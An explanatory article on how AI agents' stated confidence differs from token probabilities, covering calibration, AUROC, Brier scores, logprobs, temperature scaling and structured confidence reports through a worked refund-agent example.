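# Self-reported confidence from AI agents and how it differs from token probabilities

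## Agents, decisions and how confidence is scored

Self-reported confidence is an AI agent's own statement of how likely it is to be right, given as a number, band or phrase, such as "90%" or "high". Some agents now change bookings and move money without anyone checking each step. If their stated confidence were reliable, people could check only the steps worth checking. Testing whether it is reliable requires a record of many decisions, a judgment of whether each was right, and a way to score how closely the stated confidence matches those judgments.

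### The agent loop and a refund

An agent is built around a language model, which generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one and appends it. A model on its own only generates text, so developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, which are functions in other software that it can call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for the company's coding agent. The model outputs either a final response or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the surrounding software runs the tool and appends the output to the prompt, and the model runs again on the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user with no tool call. Developers usually add other exits, such as an error or a cap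 on the number of turns.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval in customer service as a typical job for an agent, because it calls for judgement about exceptions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists refunds among the actions a support agent can take. Suppose a shop's agent has three tools, which fetch an order, fetch the refund policy and pay a refund. A customer writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, but sends no photograph. The agent fetches the order and finds that the kettle was delivered 34 days ago. It then fetches the policy, which allows refunds for 30 days, or longer if the goods arrived damaged. The agent can now pay, refuse, or ask for a photograph. Each point where the agent commits to an output is a decision, so each of the two lookups is also a decision. The whole run, from complaint to closing message, is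 a trajectory.

A confidence figure needs a target, the proposition it is about. If the agent pays a refund and writes "90%", the target could be that the policy entitled the customer to the refund or that the customer will be satisfied, and either can be true without the other. In what follows, the target is that the agent's decision was correct under the policy, as judged by an auditor who later reads the full file.

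Stated confidence is the number an agent writes when its instructions ask for one with every decision. Token confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a model can do well on one and badly on the other, and that evaluators should state which one they test. Both are scored the same way, using a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 for each decision $i$ and a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong.

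### Calibration

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with frequency: of the decisions given 80%, about 80% are right. In symbols, for every value $p$ that the agent uses,

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p.$$

This is a property of a whole set of decisions. The kettle refund was either right or wrong, so nobody can check whether "90%" was accurate from that decision alone.

Calibration is also a weaker property than it sounds. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every refund case is perfectly calibrated if the auditor finds 70 of its 100 decisions correct. More generally, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that any constant equal to the overall success rate is calibrated but carries no information about which decisions are more likely to be right.

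The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts the $N$ decisions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

All hundred decisions by the agent that always reports 70% fall into one bin, with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is zero.

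Suppose a different agent decides 100 cases and gets 50 right, writing 99% on every case it gets right and 95% on every case it gets wrong. If one bin holds all 100 cases, the average confidence is 0.97, the accuracy is 0.50 and the ECE is 0.47. *Methodology*, the documentation for a Princeton project that tests agents' reliability, uses ten equal-width bins, which give the same result because 95% and 99% both fall in the top bin. With bins fine enough to separate the two values, the gap is 0.01 at 99% and 0.95 at 95%, so the ECE is 0.48.

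The choice of bins hardly matters in that case, but it can matter a good deal in others. Overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, and Lin and colleagues note that changing the number of bins or their edges can change which method looks best.

Small samples distort ECE more, because it averages absolute gaps and chance alone can produce them. Suppose the always-70% agent really has a 70% chance of being right each time, and the auditor reads only 20 files. The number of correct decisions will vary around 14, and the ECE will average about 0.08 even though the agent is perfectly calibrated. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) accounts for this by simulating outcomes in which each decision is right with exactly its stated probability. It repeats the simulation 300 times and uses the 95th percentile of the resulting ECEs as a floor. An observed ECE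 below the floor is no evidence of miscalibration. Two of the four groups of decisions in the paper's example fell below it.

Wrong labels also distort calibration scores. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and is confident it did so looks overconfident. The same agents were noticeably better calibrated when scored on only the 26 clean tasks.

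### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, whatever its level. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, though nobody needs the curve to understand it). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right decision and one wrong decision at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. With $n_+$ right decisions and $n_-$ wrong ones,

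$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+\, n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr).$$

The agent that always reports 70% has 70 right decisions and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. Every pair is a tie and counts as half a point, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The agent that reports 99% or 95% has 2,500 pairs, and the right decision has the higher reported confidence in all of them, so its AUROC is 1.

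Ties deserve more attention because models that report their confidence in writing tend to reuse a few numbers. Rabanser and colleagues' published formula counts only strict wins, which would give an agent that always reports 70% a misleadingly low score of 0. The project's online documentation gives ties half credit, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) does the same.

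AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so any adjustment that keeps the order leaves it unchanged. If the agent that writes 99% or 95% wrote 59% or 55% instead, its AUROC would still be 1. AUROC is undefined for an agent that never fails, and if an agent fails only five times, its AUROC depends heavily on those five cases.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

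$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose a decision has a true chance $q$ of being right and the agent states $c$. The expected score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)\,c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $c = q$. A forecaster therefore does best, in expectation, by stating the probability it holds. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules, and developers also use them as rewards when they train models to state confidence.

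Squared error mixes calibration and discrimination, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts separates them again. Group the decisions by the confidence stated, let $\bar y_k$ be the accuracy in the group that received $c_k$, and let $\bar y$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

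Reliability here means calibration error, so lower values are better. Resolution improves as the differences in accuracy between the groups grow, and higher values are better. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the agent is right, so the confidence figures don't affect it.

| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, always states 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
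| Right 50% of the time, states 99% when right and 95% when wrong | 0.451 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.451 |
| Right 50% of the time, always states 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Right 50% of the time, states 100% when right and 0% when wrong | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that states 50% for every case gets a much better Brier score than the 99%-or-95% agent, although only the latter helps the shop find its bad refunds. The uncertainty term can also make scores misleading. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% scores 0.0475 with no discrimination, so Brier scores compare two sources of confidence fairly only when both concern the same decisions.

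### Useful for ranking, useless as a probability

Suppose the shop has enough staff to check 50 of every 100 refund decisions. If they check the 50 in which the 99%-or-95% agent reports lower confidence, they catch every error. If the shop instead lets through without a check any decision with a stated confidence of 90% or more, it misses all 50 errors. This agent's scores are useful for ranking decisions, but not as probabilities. The always-70% agent's scores are accurate on average, so the finance department can budget for 30 wrong decisions in every 100. But because the scores are all the same, staff can't use them to choose which 50 decisions to check, and a random 50 will contain 15 of the 30 errors on average.

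Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With a few hundred audited cases, a shop can learn that "95%" from this agent means "wrong" and relabel its scores accordingly, which moves the agent from the second row of the table to the fourth. Relabelling can't help when an agent always reports the same number, because right and wrong answers would still share a score. Poor discrimination is therefore the more serious defect for a shop with audited cases, while poor calibration does the immediate harm to a shop that has none and must take "95%" at face value.

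Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful for deployment than a calibration measure, but *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) recommends AUROC as the more diagnostic of the two, at least for small models. Its recommendation rests on a test of a two-billion-parameter model, whose stated confidence on clean images was almost constant and fell into a single bin. On a plot of accuracy against confidence, the stated confidence looked the same as a confidence figure taken from the model's internals, but their AUROCs for spotting errors on the same predictions differed by more than 0.4.

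*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows the same effect in the terms of the Brier score. It compares recalibrated stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions that had both measures. Stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, but its resolution was half as large, 0.032 against 0.064, and its Brier score was worse, 0.171 against 0.147. Its ECE was low because the recalibrated values clustered at the low end and the models were right on only 28% of the questions. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the recalibrated confidence never rose above 50%. The models had at most seven billion parameters, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems, but a model of any size can get a low ECE by keeping its confidence close to its overall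 accuracy.

The opposite pattern also occurs. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 270 questions and found that a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. They describe this as better calibration, but AUROC does not measure calibration. Their other figures suggest that calibration was still poor. Accuracy was 63%, while average confidence was about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones, or roughly 89% overall. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so here it was at least about 0.26.

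Improving calibration does not necessarily improve discrimination, or vice versa. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a penalty on the squared error of its stated confidence. Its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures discrimination, did not rise, because the model had only changed how often it gave each of a few common confidence values. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research and web-browsing tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

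Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public leaderboard for the same project, includes an agent that is better calibrated than a lower-ranked one but worse at distinguishing its successes from its failures. The higher-ranked agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks, and the other succeeds on 62%. The higher-ranked agent has a calibration score (one minus ECE) of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the other, but its AUROC is 0.54, barely above chance, compared with 0.71. Its Brier score, also subtracted from one so that higher is better, is 0.81. It would have scored 0.84 if it had reported 80% confidence on every task.

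## What a token probability measures

Token confidence starts from numbers that a language model computes anyway. Before it picks a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the refund agent is about to write the first word of its decision, and only three words have logits high enough to matter: 4 for "pay", 2 for "refuse" and 1 for "ask". Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. So 0.84 measures how strongly the model favours "pay" over the other words it might write. The probabilities would add up to one even if all three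 decisions broke the policy.

Most answers take several tokens. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Software usually adds the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, because multiplying hundreds of small numbers can give a result too small for a computer to store.

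### Reducing many tokens to one score

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so a confidence score based on it partly measures length. A 20-token answer in which every token has probability 0.95 has a probability of only 0.36. The usual correction is the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Some developers instead use the lowest token probability, on the theory that an answer is only as reliable as its least likely token.

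These scores can rank two answers differently by confidence. For example, the agent might either request a photograph in two tokens, each with probability 0.70, or write a refund payment in eight tokens, seven with probability 0.99 and one, the amount, with probability 0.40.

| Score | Photograph request | Refund payment |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Geometric mean (length-normalised) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
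| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Both averages favour the payment because seven predictable tokens of syntax outweigh the one token that could cost the shop money. The doubtful amount does lower the minimum, but an unusual synonym in a correct sentence would lower it just as much.

Entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, not just the probability of the chosen token:

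$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If the amount has probability 0.40 and one other token has 0.60, the entropy at that position is 0.97 bits. If sixty other tokens have 0.01 each, it is 4.5 bits. Every score in the table is the same in both cases.

The choice of score also matters on real models. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses from five open reasoning models in four ways, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For three of the models, entropy and the probability of the top token were near or below chance at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. The other two scores, which also depend on how unlikely the runner-up tokens are, did better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and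 Kang, 2026) compared the geometric mean with the probability of the first token alone, on five models and four question-answering datasets. For the same answers, switching between the two scores changed the calibration error (ECE) by 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07.

Averages also depend on features of the text unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, punctuation and mathematical symbols get higher certainty than ordinary words in all five models. Later pieces of a word score higher than its first piece, presumably because the first piece mostly determines the word. A response with more digits or longer words can therefore get a higher average without being more likely to be correct. Leaving the later pieces out of the average did not reliably help.

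### Wording, meaning and truth

Suppose the agent has three possible replies to the customer: "Refund approved" with probability 0.35, "We will refund you" with probability 0.35, and "Refund refused" with probability 0.30. The first two mean the same thing, so the probability that the agent approves the refund is 0.70, although each wording has a probability of only 0.35. Neither number is the probability that the policy entitles the customer to a refund. If the policy requires a photograph that the customer hasn't sent, approval is wrong, and the agent has a 0.70 chance of making a mistake.

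When one meaning can be phrased in several ways, the most probable reply may not express the most probable meaning. If the agent had three equally likely ways of approving the refund, each would have a probability of about 0.23, and "Refund refused" would be the most probable single reply, even though the agent would still approve 70% of the time.

To get the probability of a meaning, one adds up the probabilities of all the strings that express it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write this as

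$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x),$$

where $B_x$ is a function that sorts each string $z$ into a class of equivalent answers $k$. Nobody can list every string, so they sample 50 responses per question, group them with the help of another language model or simple text matching, and count. The share of the largest group is a confidence score based on sampling agreement.

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the same groups. In the refund example, the entropy is 1.58 bits over wordings but 0.88 bits over meanings. Podolak and Verma use the example of where Charles Babbage was born. Five sampled answers of Cambridge and two of London give 0.86 bits. Babbage was most likely born in London, so the more frequent answer is probably wrong. Across their 270 questions, with ten samples each, semantic entropy still separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, although the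 most frequent answer was right only 37% of the time. It used about 14 times as many tokens as a single direct answer. Sampling can't expose an error that the model repeats every time, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

When several actions would work, an agent may split probability among them, so a low probability for each one doesn't mean the agent is likely to fail. A coding agent that needs to run a project's tests might give one third each to `pytest`, `python -m pytest` and `make test`. If all three work, the agent is certain to succeed, yet the entropy over commands is 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three options. Grouping the commands by meaning helps if the grouping software can tell that they have the same effect. It doesn't help with a refund agent that can fetch either the order or the policy first, because those are different actions, even though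 both are good first steps. An agent can also give a probability of 0.99 to a command that fails.

A token probability also differs from the probability of the event that the text describes. A model asked to toss a fair coin might give "heads" a token probability of 0.9, although the chance of heads is 0.5. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat on ten prompts about scenarios with known odds. Both models answered only with possible outcomes, but their token probabilities did not match the odds.

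In *Confidence and certainty*, the neuroscientists Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) draw a related distinction. They propose using "confidence" only for the probability that a decision or proposition is correct given the evidence, and "certainty" for all other probability distributions that the brain encodes. In these terms, a next-token distribution is closer to certainty, since it covers every token the model might write next and exists before one is chosen. The parallel is limited because a brain can hold a distribution over states of the world and use the probability of the state it chooses as its confidence in that choice. A language model's distribution is over text, so we need evidence that an answer's probability is related to whether the answer is right.

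Zhou and colleagues separate two tasks that a pooled AUROC combines: finding the questions a model tends to get right, and finding its right responses to a given question. In their example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine right on the first question, where every response scores 1, and one right on the second, where every response scores 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5, so the score is no better than chance at picking the right responses. In all five models they tested, and with all four scores, token certainty was better at the first task than the second. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, every score was close to chance on the second task. An agent's developer could therefore put more trust in token certainty when deciding which tasks need help than when choosing between candidate actions on one task.

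### Why an internal probability need not be calibrated

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of its training text. The loss is $-\log p$ of the token that came next, which is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score. It is therefore lowest on average when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in that kind of text, whether or not the text is true. If 30% of the documents that raise a question repeat a popular myth, a perfectly trained model gives the myth a probability of 30%.

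A token probability comes closest to measuring whether an answer is correct on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and its wording can't vary. The early findings came largely from such questions. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that large pretrained models were well calibrated on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 report then plotted accuracy against confidence and showed that calibration was clearly worse after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained (or base) model into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites both works for the now-standard view that post-training significantly degrades calibration.

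Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation of calibration that extends to free-form answers. If a base model gives one meaning 70% probability across a set of questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from it would lower the training loss. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. They assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn. An adjustment should be easy to learn if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely it is to end up at each meaning. The model can make this prediction for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a problem that needs pages of working.

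More than 650 experiments tested this on models of up to 72 billion parameters, using four datasets of mathematics and factual questions. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including very small ones. Many of the post-trained models were not, and they were usually overconfident. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of their responses gave it. In a comparison that isolates the training method, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers with the same loss as pretraining. A version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, was significantly miscalibrated.

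Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, and a small calculation shows why this can cause overconfidence. Let paying be right in 60% of a group of cases that the model can't tell apart, and refusing in the other 40%. If the model pays with probability $\pi$ and earns one point for each correct decision, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi,$$

which is highest at $\pi = 1$. The pretraining loss on the same cases, $-0.6\log\pi - 0.4\log(1-\pi)$, is lowest at $\pi = 0.6$. Reward alone thus pushes the probability towards one while accuracy stays at 60%.

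Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make this argument in *Know When You're Wrong* and test it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but their results support it only in part. Supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. Further reinforcement learning and DPO also lowered ECE, to 0.135 and 0.117, although the abstract describes both as degrading reliability. Only DPO reduced the AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.785. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, but that can't fully explain it, because on one set of trivia questions DPO slightly lowered accuracy and ECE still fell from 0.255 to 0.172. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that supervised training improves calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

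For reasoning models, *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes worse calibration as the general tendency after training with a simple right-or-wrong reward. Their token probabilities are also harder to interpret. The probability of an answer $a$ given only the question is a sum over every line of reasoning $r$ the model might have followed:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

The logprobs of the final answer give only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for the one line of reasoning the model followed. If that reasoning ends with "so the customer is entitled to a refund", the word "pay" will have a probability close to one, even if half of all runs would have ended in refusal. Still, in four of the five models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the final answer tokens separated right from wrong responses to the same question better than the reasoning tokens did.

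Even without any reasoning, the preceding text greatly changes the score. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and varied only the prompt before it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt the model had originally answered, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Scores after the bare question were mostly too low for the models' accuracy, while scores after the original prompt were too high in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The ranking of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76. An answer's token confidence therefore means little unless the prompt is given.

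### Temperature scaling

The standard repair for probabilities that are too extreme is to divide every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With $T = 2$, the agent's 0.84 for "pay" becomes 0.63. Developers also use this formula to make generated text more or less varied. For calibration, they collect decisions with known outcomes, find the $T$ that minimises the log loss on them, and apply it to new decisions.

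With only two options, temperature scaling can't change how decisions rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. At $T = 3$, for example, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.79 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.68. With more options the ranking can change, because the result also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident on some kinds of task and underconfident on others. The fit also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang found that a calibration map fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

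### The probability of "yes"

A different approach changes the question. The developer shows the model its own answer, asks "Is this answer correct?" and reads off the probability that the next token is "Yes". Kadavath and colleagues introduced a version of this in 2022 under the name P(True). Xie and colleagues divide by the total for both permitted replies:

$$c = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}.$$

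Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.30, "No" has 0.10, and other openings such as "The" or "Actually" share the remaining 0.60. Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No" gives a score of 0.75. Without this normalisation, the score would be 0.30, mainly because the model might not follow the instruction to reply in one word. Across the seven tasks, some of which used the probabilities of answer labels instead of a yes/no question, normalisation raised the average AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.54 to 0.75. It made almost no difference to GLM-4, presumably because that model already kept to the permitted replies.

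Another approach is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability it gives to "Yes" as its confidence. This avoids much of the trouble with wording because there are only two replies, and the probability is now about whether the answer is correct. For example, an agent with three good commands to choose from may have only a one-third chance of choosing `pytest`, but can still put 0.99 on "Yes" when asked whether `pytest` will work. This approach is a hybrid, since the model judges its own answer, as it does when it states a confidence, but the number comes from the token probabilities.

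The score is still the probability of a piece of text, with the usual defects. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the five models that Xie and colleagues tested had useful AUROCs, between 0.75 and 0.86, but poor calibration, with ECEs between 0.18 and 0.41. The scores bunched near zero and one. When the untreated Qwen model looked up documents only if its score fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of lookups only from 25% to 31%. Temperature scaling can spread such scores out, except when "No" is not among the 20 most likely tokens. Xie and colleagues count any token outside those 20 as zero, so the score is then exactly 1 at any temperature.

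*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), models that grade other models' work through next-token probabilities are also badly overconfident, and the order of the options affects their verdicts.

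### Access to the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities, but hosted models don't always return them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested log probabilities through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, and 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Anthropic has never offered logprobs, Google gives them for the 20 most likely tokens, and OpenAI gives none for its GPT-5 models. Developers' own tests of OpenAI and Google models don't fully match this account. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got logprobs from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, in at least some cases with reasoning switched off, though requests for several alternatives per token often failed. In another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a different developer got an empty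 list whenever structured output was on. That setting makes the model reply in a fixed machine-readable format, which a developer would want for an agent's decisions.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users have since reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for logprobs from the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews, which used to work, now fail. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that they were available from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. These reports all concern models older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so developers who use the newer ones need to test for themselves. Where logprobs are missing, a developer can still sample a decision several times and count how often the results agree, or ask the agent to state its confidence.

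## What an agent reports with each decision

A confidence report is a structured record that an agent attaches to one decision. It contains at least the decision, the target and the stated confidence. Most designs add assessments of relevant factors, such as whether evidence is missing, and some add a recommended next step. Software can use separate fields more easily than a paragraph of hedged prose. For example, a program can hold back every payment marked "evidence missing".

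### The target

If the customer with the cracked kettle still hasn't sent a photograph, the agent could give five different confidence figures without contradicting itself.

| Target | Proposition | Possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The policy entitles this customer to a refund | 70% |
| Action | Paying $80 now would be correct under the policy | 55% |
| Step | Asking for a photograph is a good next move | 95% |
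| Whole task | The case will end with the outcome the policy requires | 85% |
| Capability | The agent can settle damage claims of this kind | 90% |

The agent gives a lower figure for paying now than for entitlement because the policy may also require proof that the agent hasn't seen. It gives the highest figure for asking for a photograph because that makes sense whether or not the kettle arrived cracked. Capability concerns a class of cases and depends on the agent's tools. If the refund tool can't return money to a gift card, the agent can't settle any gift-card purchase, however clear the customer's entitlement. A report that contains only "95%" could lead someone to approve a payment when the agent was sure only that it should ask a question.

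Confidence in single steps is also a poor guide to confidence in the task. Suppose a task has twenty necessary steps, and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all twenty right is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time. Recovering from errors greatly improves the odds. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, only 2.5% of steps stay wrong, and the chance of success rises to 60%. If it repairs 80% of them, the chance is 82%.

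Errors with a shared cause also change the result. Suppose an agent misreads the task 5% of the time, gets every step wrong when it does, and makes no other mistakes. Like the first agent, it gets 95% of its steps right, but it succeeds at 95% of its tasks. Calculating the chance of success from a list of step confidences therefore also requires knowing how often the agent recovers from errors and how correlated its errors are.

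### What an agent can inspect

The supporting assessments are most useful when they concern things the agent can look at. In the kettle case, evidence is missing because there is no photograph. Sources would conflict if the customer wrote that the kettle came last week, because the order record shows delivery 34 days ago. The request would be ambiguous if the customer wrote only "please sort this out", which could mean a refund or a replacement. Rule coverage is incomplete because the policy allows more than 30 days for damaged goods without giving the new limit. A tool failure could be an order lookup that timed out, or one that returned an empty list, which might mean there is no order or the search broke.

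The shop's software can check some of these without the model, such as whether a lookup returned an error or the file contains no image. Ambiguity and rule coverage depend on how the model interprets the text, so the agent can get them wrong in the same way it gets decisions wrong.

No field captures a false belief that the agent doesn't suspect. If the policy page is last year's and nothing on it shows its age, the agent will find the evidence complete, the sources consistent and the rule clear, and its decision may still be wrong. A longer checklist only partly helps. Writing about robots and other planning systems in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) point out that designers can't list every way their assumptions might fail, and that software to check all the assumptions could take more computing power than the decision algorithm.

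Each report should have separate fields for confidence and stakes. A refund of $80 and a refund of $8,000 deserve the same confidence if the evidence is equally good, although the shop may want far more certainty before it pays the larger one. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of large refunds but reports 60% confidence because its instructions stress caution with large sums. Auditors will find it underconfident on large refunds, and the shop can't tell whether a 60% reflects weak evidence or a large payment. The shop's software already has the amount, so it can fill in the stakes field without asking the model.

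### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

The idea of breaking confidence into factors is older than language-model agents. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), is for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. A program called a solver uses the model to find a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every state. Their running example is a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network without being caught by a pursuer.

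FaMSeC has five indicators. The last column below carries each question over to the refund agent.

| Indicator | Question about the planner | Refund equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the system turn the user's wishes into the right task? | Does the customer want a refund or a replacement? |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the real world? | Are the order record and the policy page accurate? |
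| Solver quality | Is the approximate plan good enough? | Did the agent reason correctly from the policy? |
| Expected outcome | Will the plan lead to acceptable results? | Is the payment likely to be correct? |
| Past performance | How did similar tasks go? | How often did auditors approve earlier damage refunds? |

Israelsen and colleagues work out calculations for two of the five, expected outcome and solver quality. For expected outcome, the agent simulates its policy many times and gives each run a score $z$, such as the total reward. An evaluator sets the lowest acceptable score, $z^*$. The agent then compares the average amount by which runs exceed the standard with the average amount by which they fall short:

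$$U = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z - z^*, 0)\bigr], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(z^* - z, 0)\bigr], \qquad I_O = \frac{U - L}{U + L}.$$

The indicator $I_O$ runs from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard. (The published formula also has a parameter for the steepness of the curve, which is 1 here.)

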